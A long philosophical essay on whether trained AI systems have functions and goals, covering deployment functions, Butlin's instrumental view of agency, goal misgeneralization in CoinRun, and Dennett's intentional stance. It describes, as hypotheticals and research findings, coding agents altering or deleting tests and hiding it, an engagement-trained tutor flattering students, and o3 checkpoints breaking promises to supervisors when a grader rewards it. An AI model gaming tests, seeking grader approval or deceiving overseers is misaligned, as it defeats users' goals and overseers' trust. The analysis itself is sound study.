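On an etiological theory, the detector's function is at first still to detect quarters, and every balboa it accepts is an error. This could change if Panamanian buyers like the machine and order more, since the new machines would exist partly because an earlier one accepted balboas. On Cummins's theory, the detector has the function of accepting balboas relative to the machine's ability to sell drinks in Panama, and there is no error to explain.

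If human use determines the machine's function, the function changes as soon as the new owner puts the machine to work. This seems right to me, because the owner would call for a repair if the machine started rejecting balboas, even though it came from America.

The detector can change jobs easily because the two coins are physically alike. Moving a language model to a new job is usually harder, because what counts as success there may be very different from what earned reward in training.

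### Functions that nobody had in mind

The engineers who built the drinks machine knew what each part was supposed to do, but nobody knows this about most parts of a large neural network, because training produced them. In *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (2024), Hurshman concludes that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, since engineers lack the necessary beliefs about them. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, describes and rejects this argument.

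The paper defines a deployment function in two steps. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X when people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component then has the deployment function F when it contributes to one of the system's deployment functions by doing F. So people must have a purpose for the whole system, but they needn't have any beliefs about its parts.

The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plates and resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the plates made it survive. According to the paper, the minerals therefore had the function of forming plates. In the same way, a circuit in a chatbot could have the function of tracking dates because people use the chatbot to answer questions about history.

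I think the Roman case answers Hurshman's argument. The resulting account is close to Cummins's, except that people's purposes determine which ability is to be explained. The paper claims a further advantage, that deployment functions allow for malfunction. Because the system is supposed to do its job, a component that doesn't make its characteristic contribution is malfunctioning rather than just playing a different role.

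But by the paper's own definition, a component has a function only if it contributes something, and the ruined curve circuit on the phone contributes nothing. The definition has to refer to what the component does in a working copy of the network. We can fix this in a way Cummins couldn't, because people want the phone to recognize wheels, which explains why the original network is the standard and the compressed one is defective.

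A more serious difficulty is that "design, deploy or use" covers many people. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write fake letters from a bank, writing them is one of its deployment functions, and when it refuses, it fails to perform that function. But its developer may have designed it to refuse. We can say that it works for the developer and not for the fraudster, but then there is no single answer to what the chatbot is for.

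Even one user's purpose can be hard to identify. Vaccari and Parente (2025), in *Artefacts as Realizers*, imagine a man who opens an expensive bottle of wine to impress his rich father-in-law. They ask whether the corkscrew's function is to open the wine, to impress the father-in-law or to secure the man's finances. Most people would say it is to open the wine, but the definition of a deployment function doesn't explain why.

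The paper's main argument for using deployment functions rather than etiological ones is that they suit the practice of interpretability. Researchers usually want to know how a model does the tasks we now use it for, and why it fails at them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the field's aim as working out the function of a network's components, which can be done without training records. But training history matters to someone who wants to know why a coding agent keeps changing the tests, because the cause may be a habit that training strengthened and no user wants.

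### A tutor that keeps students talking

Suppose a company trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each minute that people keep chatting. The chatbot learns to flatter people, wander off the subject and end each message by hinting at something interesting to come. A school then deploys it as an algebra tutor, and a student asks how to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20. A good tutor would help the student subtract 5, divide by 3 and reach *x* = 5. The chatbot praises the question, tells a story about ancient Babylon and promises a clever trick in the next message. The student keeps chatting for forty minutes without learning how to solve the equation.

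| Account of function | What the chatbot is for | When it malfunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Etiological | Keeping people in the conversation | When students lose interest and leave, even if they have learned the algebra |
| Systemic | Nothing by itself, though it has a role in any larger system that relies on it | Never, since a missing ability is only a missing ability |
| Deployment | Teaching algebra | When students stay but don't learn |

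The etiological answer needs qualifying if the students are very unlike the people who chatted with the bot during training. The bot may then fail to hold their attention without being defective, just as a mouse that can't run from a cat under water isn't defective.

The systemic answer is more informative about the parts. Whatever produces the teasing last line has the function of drawing another message from the student, relative to the chatbot's ability to hold attention. If the chatbot can also teach, the same line might get students to try another problem, and whatever produces it would then have a second function relative to teaching. The chatbot as a whole might have a role in the school that nobody planned, such as keeping the class quiet.

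If the chatbot's function comes from its deployment, that function depends on who is deploying it. If the company charges the school by the minute, the company is still using the chatbot to hold attention, so the forty-minute lesson is a success for the company even though it fails the school.

A parent who wants to predict what the chatbot will do should ask how the company trained it, because the habits that earned reward are probably still there. But if the parent wants to know whether the school should get its money back, the training doesn't excuse poor tutoring, because the school bought a tutor. The school could also train the chatbot further, with students' quiz results as the reward, which would start to bring its etiological function closer to its deployment function.

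None of this shows that the chatbot is *trying* to keep the student there, since a teasing last line could be just a habit.

### Whose goals they are

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, makes a stronger claim, about goals as well as functions. Popa grants that AI systems can have a kind of agency and can pursue a goal under changing conditions without anyone stepping in. But in Popa's view, people set that goal when they design the system, and any goals the system sets itself are sub-goals that serve the designers' goal.

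Popa's example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. When the evidence is unclear, the app overestimates the risk that a user will self-harm. This policy is sensible because the designers want people to seek help, not because of how the software works. Popa contrasts this with animals, to which we can attribute the goals of survival and reproduction without mentioning anyone's plans. Popa thinks that even if researchers made artificial organisms that could reproduce, the overall goals of the research project would explain why the organisms reproduced. Popa's main concern is who is responsible when such systems fail.

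This seems to explain correctly why the app is cautious. But the goal could still be the app's own even if the designers chose it, just as the employee who carries out a boss's plan can have a goal that someone else chose.

Popa could reply that designers do more than choose the goal, because their purposes remain the standard for the finished app. If it stopped getting people to seek help, they would change it. But that is a fact about the app's deployment function. Workers on Cummins's assembly line can have goals even though they also have functions in someone else's plan and the factory may replace them if they don't perform those functions.

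The claim about sub-goals is least convincing when training goes wrong. Suppose a coding agent changes the tests, although its developers and its user all wanted working code. If the agent has a goal in doing this, that goal isn't a sub-goal of theirs, because it defeats what they wanted. Popa can rightly say that the agent has failed to serve a human goal. Whether it has also achieved a goal of its own depends on what the agent is like, which we can't learn by asking what its makers intended.

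## How learning could give a system goals as well as functions

If a coding agent changes the tests when nobody wanted it to, it probably does so because of what it learned. The philosopher Fred Dretske went further, holding that when an internal state comes to control behaviour through learning, the state is a kind of thought and the behaviour it controls is action.

Butlin sets out Dretske's theory as three conditions. For an output of type B to be an action:

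- The system must have internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment.
- The system must learn to produce B when it is in an R-state.
- It must learn this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in front of it. While exploring, the bird pecks at a few red pellets, finds that they taste good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Pecking at red pellets is now an action in the full sense. Dretske also thought that the visual state had become a belief that a red pellet is there. The bird uses the state as a sign of red pellets, and it learned to peck in that state because the sign was reliable.

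Dretske therefore explains the pecking by past events. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the idea with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature explains why the heater comes on now, but not why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. It does that because someone wired it that way. Dretske called the fall in temperature a triggering cause and the wiring a structuring cause, and thought that beliefs and desires explain behaviour as structuring causes. In the bird, learning set up the connection that leads to pecking.

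Dennett asked why evolution or a designer couldn't give a system goals just as well as learning could. Butlin answers that thermostats would then count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that this doesn't fully justify the learning requirement. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests that engineers could load a machine in advance with states that would acquire particular contents later. Dretske, by contrast, concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because nothing can be both artificial and a product of learning, which is hard to believe given that trained networks seem to be both.

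### What the image classifier lacks

Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. The pattern in AlexNet that correlates with pictures of pandas meets them, since the network learned to output "panda" partly because of that correlation. So labelling a picture "panda" is an action on Dretske's theory, even though AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. Its answers did not affect which picture came next. DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari video games about as well as people do. It received the pixels on the screen and the game score, and chose joystick moves, but nobody told it the correct move. Each move affected what it saw next, and a move that scored nothing could be necessary to reach the part of the game where it could score points.

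Butlin builds this difference into a definition, the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Learning is part of the process that leads it to produce some of its outputs selectively, in response to particular inputs.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how inputs and outputs lead to further inputs must influence the process, and the process must have the function of promoting a specific form of feedback, such as reward, over episodes of interaction with the environment.

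Butlin intends this as an account of having goals too, since on this view all and only agents have goals. Goals belong to whole systems, because it is the whole system that interacts with its environment over an episode. The account isn't meant to cover everything people call a goal, so it doesn't, for example, describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind.

### How a reward reaches earlier actions

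In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas uses the example of making coffee to distinguish reward from expected value. In the simplest version, only drinking the coffee is rewarding. Grinding the beans is a chore, but it has expected value because it leads to coffee. A system that learns only from immediate reward would never grind the beans.

DQN's method, Q-learning, solves this by keeping an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it revises the estimate:

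new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *R* is the reward the action earned, *s*′ is the new situation, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. Haas compares the general method to weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90 percent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60 percent, you can lower Monday's forecast without waiting for Saturday.

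Suppose a small game starts with an apple and a key. Eating the apple earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key earns nothing, but the player can then open a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let every estimate start at 0. The system tries actions at random at first, and happens to take the key and open the chest. The updates are:

- Taking the key: 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0] = 0
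- Opening the chest: 0 + 0.5 × [10 + 0 − 0] = 5

Nothing has yet told the system that the key is worth having. But the next time it takes the key, it arrives in a situation where the best action has an estimate of 5:

- Taking the key: 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0] = 2.25

The estimate for the apple cannot rise above 1, so a system that picks the highest estimate will now take the key. With more practice, the estimates approach 10 for opening the chest and 9 for taking the key.

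The system now takes the key because taking it has led to the chest. However, its estimates are only numbers attached to actions, and it may not represent the chest internally while it reaches for the key. AlexNet's training was different because it never made a label more likely on account of the pictures that label led to.

### Planners, slot machines and frozen systems

Q-learning is only one way to meet the conditions. R-Max learns tables of what each action leads to and how much reward each situation gives, and then looks ahead a fixed number of steps. Monte Carlo control plays a game to the end many times and averages the total reward that followed each action. The situations its actions led to affect these totals, and Butlin thinks that is enough to meet the conditions, even though the algorithm keeps no record of those situations.

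On Butlin's view, planning without learning doesn't make a system an agent. If programmers give a system a complete model of its environment and it calculates the best course of action, it has learned nothing. A traditional chess program whose programmers supplied the rules and the method for scoring positions would therefore have no goals, even though it may look much further ahead than DQN. Butlin's reason is that planners have little autonomy. But Dung treats autonomy and goal-directedness as separate dimensions, and it isn't obvious why a system with little autonomy couldn't have the goal of winning.

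Butlin also excludes most systems that solve "bandit" problems, which are named after slot machines. For example, a program might repeatedly choose one of five levers and learn which pays best. Pulling a lever doesn't change which levers are available next, so the program can't reach a better situation later by accepting a poor result now.

Engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough and then use it with a fixed policy. Butlin thinks such a system is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. A system isn't an agent before training starts, and it becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does.

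One could instead require that an agent still be able to learn. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise their field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. They would like researchers to study systems that keep adapting, though they don't make continued learning a requirement. Language models' weights usually stay fixed while people use them, so this requirement would exclude a frozen coding agent however well it pursued a task. That seems a serious drawback in a definition of having goals.

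On Butlin's view, base models aren't agents, because their predictions never affected their later inputs during training. When people use a base model to write, its outputs become part of its later inputs, but it has never learned to use this. Butlin adds that a base model might learn to consider which words could come later, but this wouldn't make it an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better. So Butlin's view implies that neither the base model nor the calculator has a goal, whereas Dung denies one only to the calculator.

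### The supervised mimic

Suppose someone records the moves DQN makes on millions of screens, and trains a second network by supervised learning to give the same move for the same screen. If the training goes well, the copy plays as DQN does, so in the game with the key and the chest, it leaves the apple and takes the key.

Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. Its moves are useful for scoring points, and that usefulness explains why DQN makes them. But the copy's training only compared each of its moves with the recorded one, so usefulness played no part in how the copy learned. If DQN had taken the apple every time, the copy would have learned to take the apple just as readily.

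This case shows why Butlin's conditions have to be connected. The copy produces its outputs selectively as a result of learning, and those outputs have instrumental value in a sense, but the learning was not sensitive to that value.

### Applying the view to language models

Butlin doesn't give verdicts on the ways developers now train chatbots and coding agents, so applying the view to them takes some interpretation.

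When developers train a chatbot on single replies, the model receives a prompt, writes a reply and gets a score. *Back to Basics* (2024) argues that this amounts to a bandit problem, because the score arrives only when the reply is finished and one can treat the whole reply as a single action. On that description, a chatbot with only this training isn't an agent. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) describes the same kind of training as a series of decisions, in which each token is an action and the situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. Every token then changes the model's next input, and the reply is an episode.

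*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that developers use both descriptions, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats them as compatible. But whether a chatbot has goals shouldn't depend on which description an engineer prefers, so it is more helpful to look at what training does. In the bandit-style version, the training program gives every token the score of the whole reply. An opening phrase that tends to lead to good replies therefore becomes more likely, even if it isn't worth much by itself. This is close to Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts.

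On the other hand, the opening phrase changes only the model's own draft, since no user or tool responds until the reply is complete. Butlin treats a translation program's whole sentence as its output, even though the program builds it word by word, which suggests treating a chatbot's whole reply the same way. The answer depends on whether a system's own draft can be part of its environment, which the instrumental view doesn't settle. Even if it can, this training doesn't train the model to accept a worse reply now for the sake of a better conversation later, so any goals it produced would probably concern the reply in progress.

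Training on many-step tool use is a much clearer case. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers trained a model to research questions and write reports. Each research task is an episode. At each step, the model receives the user's request, everything it has written so far and its tools' results. Its actions include choosing which tools to call. Training can therefore make a search more likely because of the report that its results later made possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the difficulties this creates, such as working out which of 50 steps caused a failure when feedback comes only at the end. A training method that handles such difficulties well has to be sensitive to the instrumental value of each step.

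Developers train some tool-using models differently, by having them reproduce transcripts of successful work. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) classes this as behavioural cloning (learning by imitation) and reports that research is shifting towards reinforcement learning. A model that learned to use tools only by copying another agent's transcripts is a real example of the mimic.

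*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mentions an awkward intermediate case, training on successful transcripts, as one alternative to reinforcement learning. Suppose developers have a model attempt a thousand bugs, keep the 200 transcripts in which it fixed them, train the model to imitate those, and repeat the process with the improved model. Each update is imitation, as it is for the mimic. But the model is imitating its own past behaviour, selected by whether it fixed the bug. The overall process works much like reinforcement learning, so the model should qualify. To apply Butlin's view, then, we need to know where the transcripts came from as well as how the weights changed.

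Many coding agents have been through several of these stages. Since Butlin thinks agency can develop gradually, it may be best to say that some of their outputs are actions and others aren't. For example, an agent's habit of running the tests before editing anything may come from reinforcement, while the polite summary at the end may come only from imitation.

### Can behavioural twins differ in their goals?

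Many people will find it hard to accept that DQN has goals and a perfect copy of it doesn't. Ludwig makes a similar objection to Dretske. If you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still be comfortable explaining their actions by citing their reasons. You couldn't be describing their history of learning, because they wouldn't have one. Butlin, by contrast, accepts that on the instrumental view Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first.

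Butlin defends the appeal to history by arguing that ignoring it would obscure the difference between AlexNet and DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. If we looked only at what happens inside them at that moment, we would miss that DQN makes its moves because of what such moves led to in the past.

This is a good argument for including history when we explain behaviour, but it does little to show that the mimic has no goal. Two frozen coding agents could respond identically to every possible input even though one learned by reinforcement and the other by copying the first. If both delete a failing test and then hide the deletion, anyone deciding whether to give them access to a company's servers should treat them the same way, and it would be strange to say that only one was trying to avoid getting caught.

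Real copies are rarely perfect. A copy has learned what to do in the situations someone recorded, and may act quite differently in others. If the chest moves and both systems keep learning, DQN can find the new route by trial and error, while the copy needs new recordings. A history of reinforcement is therefore evidence that a system will keep reaching an outcome when circumstances change. This makes the history a good reason to expect a goal, though it isn't part of what a goal is.

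Ludwig raises another difficulty for Dretske that also affects goals. If I believe that you have insulted me, I might do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. A history in which one internal state came to cause one movement can't explain all of these. Likewise, saying that an agent wants the tests to pass is useful largely because it covers things the agent never did in training, such as exploiting a bug in a testing program it has never seen. We can't infer how far its behaviour will extend in this way from knowing that reinforcement shaped it.

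Dung's account is more permissive because it ties basic goal-directedness to whether attributing goals helps people predict, understand or control a system. On this account, the mimic can have goals without having DQN's history. This seems the better conclusion, although the account depends heavily on what counts as helpful prediction.

### The reward and the goal

By convention, researchers call nearly any system trained by reinforcement learning an "agent", whether or not it plans or has goals. "Policy" is a safer word because it doesn't imply anything about how the system computes its outputs.

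It is similarly risky to assume that a system's goal must be reward. According to the reward hypothesis, a well-known principle in reinforcement learning, all goals can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a numerical reward. Abel and colleagues point out that this holds only under certain conditions. One is that, of any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good, and some people doubt that a walk on the beach and a breakfast can always be compared in this way. Even if the hypothesis is true, it shows only that a designer can express any goal as a reward, and a system trained on that reward may have learned something else.

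Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what became the standard example. They trained networks on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the trained player still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

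Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The player kept its abilities in the new levels but appeared to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The reward was correctly specified, since the player earned it only for getting the coin. But in every training level, going right earned the same reward as going for the coin, so training did not favor learning one over the other. The frog raises the same problem, with flies in place of the coin and small, dark, moving things in place of the right-hand wall.

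This exposes a gap in the instrumental view. The CoinRun player meets Butlin's conditions because it learned which moves lead to later reward. If that means its goal is to get reward, then running past the coin was a mistake by its own standards, but if its goal is to go right, it did well. Meeting the conditions shows that the player has a goal, but not which one. Its behaviour in the new levels suggests that its goal is to go right.

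Counting coins alone would have been misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which a program that chose randomly among moves to the right got the coin 55.5 percent of the time, just by running into it. The trained player did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one recorded case, it jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin was in view behind it.

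Even "go right" may be too simple a description of the player's goal. The networks had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward would follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and that seeing the coin made no noticeable difference to those values. They then made the wall passable. An actor pursuing what the critic valued would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Inferring the player's goal from its value estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer. The result also makes the player look more like a system with a skilful habit of moving in one direction than one trying to reach a place.

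Another of their experiments resembles the game with the apple and the key. The player earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the player went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Temporal-difference learning could produce this behavior because it gives a key value based on the chest that usually follows. A system can then keep seeking keys even when there are too few chests to use them on.

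More varied training helps the player learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the player's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the basic result and found that a player trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. This works because pursuing one candidate goal earns different rewards from pursuing the other during training.

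### When the learned goal may be the score

The CoinRun player had no information about being in training, but a language model's training data includes a lot of text about how developers train and grade language models, so it could learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. More varied training might not correct this, because a model that aims to please the grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

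Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that merely earn it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they change what a model believes about its grader and check whether its behaviour changes to match. They don't count high scores as evidence of reward-seeking because, as they note, citing Turner, a model can reliably earn high reward without any internal representation of reward.

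The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. A model that wants to please users should follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, and one that wants the grader's approval should follow the grader's. The documents must give the two parties conflicting preferences because, when the researchers described only one party's preferences, models tended to infer that everyone else shared them. To check the method, they applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

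They then studied saved copies of o3, an OpenAI model, from different points in its reinforcement learning and before any safety training. One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. This table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Copy of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
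|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two sets of documents grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, while how it settled conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The documents may have had side effects, since the early copy broke its promise less often after reading either set than it had before, but that can't easily explain why the gap widened so much.

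So reinforcement learning can leave a system with an accidental substitute like going right, but it can also produce a model whose behaviour depends heavily on what it expects to score well. Højmark and colleagues treat this dependence as a matter of degree that can vary between kinds of task, so a model that pursues the grader's approval when it writes code might not do so in ordinary conversation. Their test also can't distinguish a model that pursues a high score for its own sake from one that does so only to avoid being retrained, since both would do whatever they expect the grader to reward.

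## The intentional stance: goals as what best predicts behaviour

To play chess against a computer, you need some idea of its next move, but you don't need to know whether its skill came from programmers, training or accident. Daniel Dennett based a theory of belief and desire on this kind of prediction. On this theory, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by attributing that goal to it, however it came to behave that way.

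### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, sets out three strategies that the computer's opponent could use:

- *The physical stance.* You start from the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature. In principle you could trace the electric current from the keyboard through every circuit until a move came out. In practice people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that the machine won't reply because it isn't plugged in.
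- *The design stance.* You ignore the physics and assume that every part does its job. If you have the program, you can follow its instructions by hand and get the right move, unless the machine malfunctions.
- *The intentional stance.* You assume that the machine will pick a good move, given the aim of winning, the rules of chess and its information about the board. Then you look for the best move yourself.

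The intentional stance is the riskiest, since it fails when the machine breaks and also when the program plays badly. But Dennett thought it was already the only practical way to predict the best programs of 1971, because even their designers could no longer predict them from the design. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (Bridewell, 2022) makes the same point about AlphaGo, which played Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Lee couldn't work out its moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win.

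In 1971 Dennett treated the choice of stance as purely practical and didn't claim that chess computers really have beliefs and desires. Ten years later he made the stronger claim that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

### Working out what a system ought to want

That claim comes from Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, which gives the procedure in four steps:

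1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will do what is rational in the light of those beliefs and desires.

We start by assuming that the system believes every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, such as a lie that the system had good reason to accept. For people, we assume basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort, and then add a desire for whatever they think is the best means to these.

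Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a calendar program that puts 29 February in the wrong years. The agent has read the error message and the file that handles leap years, so it ought to know where the fault is. It also ought to want the calendar to work. You can therefore predict that it will edit that file and run the tests again, even if you know nothing about its weights and can't guess the exact edit. Predictions from the intentional stance usually narrow the possibilities without identifying the exact action. In a typical chess position, they will cut a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

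Step 3 is hard to apply to trained systems because the desires a system ought to have, given its purpose, are the ones its makers hoped for. By that rule, the CoinRun player ought to have wanted the coin. When a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the system knows or how much it values various things, and only later doubt its rationality. After watching the player run past a few coins, we would decide that it wanted to go right, and our predictions would improve. But someone who can revise beliefs and desires without limit can make any behaviour look rational.

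### The lectern and the thermostat

Dennett's example of this is a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does.

The lectern doesn't count as having beliefs and desires because we already knew it would do nothing and picked the belief and the desire to fit. An attribution has to give us predictive power we didn't have before. Attributing beliefs and desires to people, animals and complicated computers does give us that power, and often no other method is practical.

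This requirement distinguishes between some of the earlier cases. Saying that a pocket calculator wants the right sum doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from knowing that it is for doing sums. AlexNet's labels are no easier to predict if we say that it wants to get them right. The goal that Dung attributed to the base model, accurate text prediction, only leads us to expect plausible text, which we already expected because developers trained the model to produce it. But if we suppose that DQN wants points, we can predict that it will leave the apple and take the key, without having seen it play that game. The same is true of the network that learned by copying DQN's moves, since only behaviour counts here.

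The thermostat is an awkward case because an engineer can predict its behaviour perfectly well from its design. Dennett still includes it, as the lowest case on a scale that runs up to human beings. Its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature, since the same mechanism, attached to a different sensor and switch, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. An engineer could add an eye that spots shivering people, enough geography for the device to expect Winnipeg to be cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about heat and about the room it is in. On this view, real belief does not begin at any particular point on the scale.

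Many people think a theory must be mistaken if it implies that thermostats have beliefs. Dennett gives them more to object to by noting that the intentional strategy also works, at least a little, on clams, on apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that it is spring, and on lightning, which "wants" the best path to the ground.

One reply is that we can say everything from thermostats to people "wants" things without much harm, as long as we remember how little this implies for the simplest systems. A reader commenting on *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay that defends using the stance on language models, points out that nobody who says a thermostat wants the room warm expects it to make long-term plans. In effect, we take different intentional stances towards thermostats and people, and these lead to different predictions. So "the model wants to help" is not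 very informative until someone says which other predictions come with it.

Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a stricter rule, the unity condition, which would exclude the thermostat. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. They are united by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat has one mechanism, which already explains everything its supposed desire would explain. The coding agent fits this rule well. It may rewrite a function, install a missing package or alter a test, and these actions have little in common except that they help the tests to pass. Chess programs are a less clear case, because a program may run the same search procedure before every move. If that counts as a single mechanical explanation,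 the rule excludes Dennett's main example.

### Patterns in dots

Talk of goals might be only a useful fiction. Dennett (1991) responds to this objection in *Real Patterns* with an account of what makes any pattern real.

Picture ten rows of ninety dots, in which each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so that the whole looks like five black bars. You could send this picture to someone by listing the colour of all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers). Or you could send the rule, which is much shorter. Now let random errors flip some of the dots. You can still send the rule, followed by a list of exceptions. If *p* is the share of dots that are wrong, the best way of coding the exceptions takes on average about

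900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] bits.

That comes to 73 bits when 1 percent of the dots are wrong, 730 when 25 percent are, and 900 when half are. In the last case the rule saves nothing, and the bars have disappeared. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description. The bars would therefore still be there even if creatures with different eyes missed them.

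He then applies this to goals using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and all others go off. Nothing in this world is hidden or random, yet you can arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. You could predict the computer's next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or you could suppose that it wants to win and work out a good move in your head.

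Knowing the rule for the cells doesn't rule out that something in the grid is playing chess. Similarly, a developer can read every weight in a trained network, and could in principle calculate every output, but that doesn't show that "it wants the tests to pass" is false.

A pattern can be real without being the only one, or the best one for every purpose. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones dismisses as noise and is wrong only 5 percent of the time, but works much harder on each prediction. Both get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how much work each prediction takes and how much harm a mistake does.

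Assuming that a coding agent wants the tests to pass might let us predict four out of five of its choices with almost no effort. Adding that after three failures it wants to finish might raise that to nine out of ten. Someone assigning the agent routine jobs could reasonably use the simpler description, but someone deciding whether it may touch a bank's servers should want the fuller one.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

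This looks like an admission that goals depend on the observer. A critic could add that a clever enough observer wouldn't need the intentional stance. Dennett discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians predict everything people do from physics alone. To them we are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. Do we then have no beliefs from their point of view?

Dennett answers that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian and a human overhear a telephone call in which a woman learns that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn of the wheel and every near miss on the way, and its method misses the fact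 that the car would have arrived by nearly any route. What people do follows a pattern that stays the same when the physical details change, and the pattern exists even if nobody looks for it.

This seems a good reply to the charge that observers invent goals, but it doesn't settle which goal a system has when two attributions predict its behaviour about equally well. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of one person could be equally reliable over the long run and still predict different choices in a major decision. A defender of the interpretation that got the decision wrong could treat that case as noise, and no deeper fact would make the other interpretation correct.

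Suppose two teams have predicted a coding agent's behaviour equally well, but one thinks it wants working code and the other thinks it wants the approval of whoever is checking. On Dennett's view, there may be no fact about which team has found its real goal. This is uncomfortable because the teams disagree about what the agent will do when it can hide a failure. But their records may be equal only because nobody has yet put the agent in a situation where the two goals would lead to different behaviour. Højmark and colleagues created such situations by making the grader's wishes conflict with the users'. Dennett's conclusion is plausible only if the teams still predict equally well in that kind of test.

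### The machine with every answer written down

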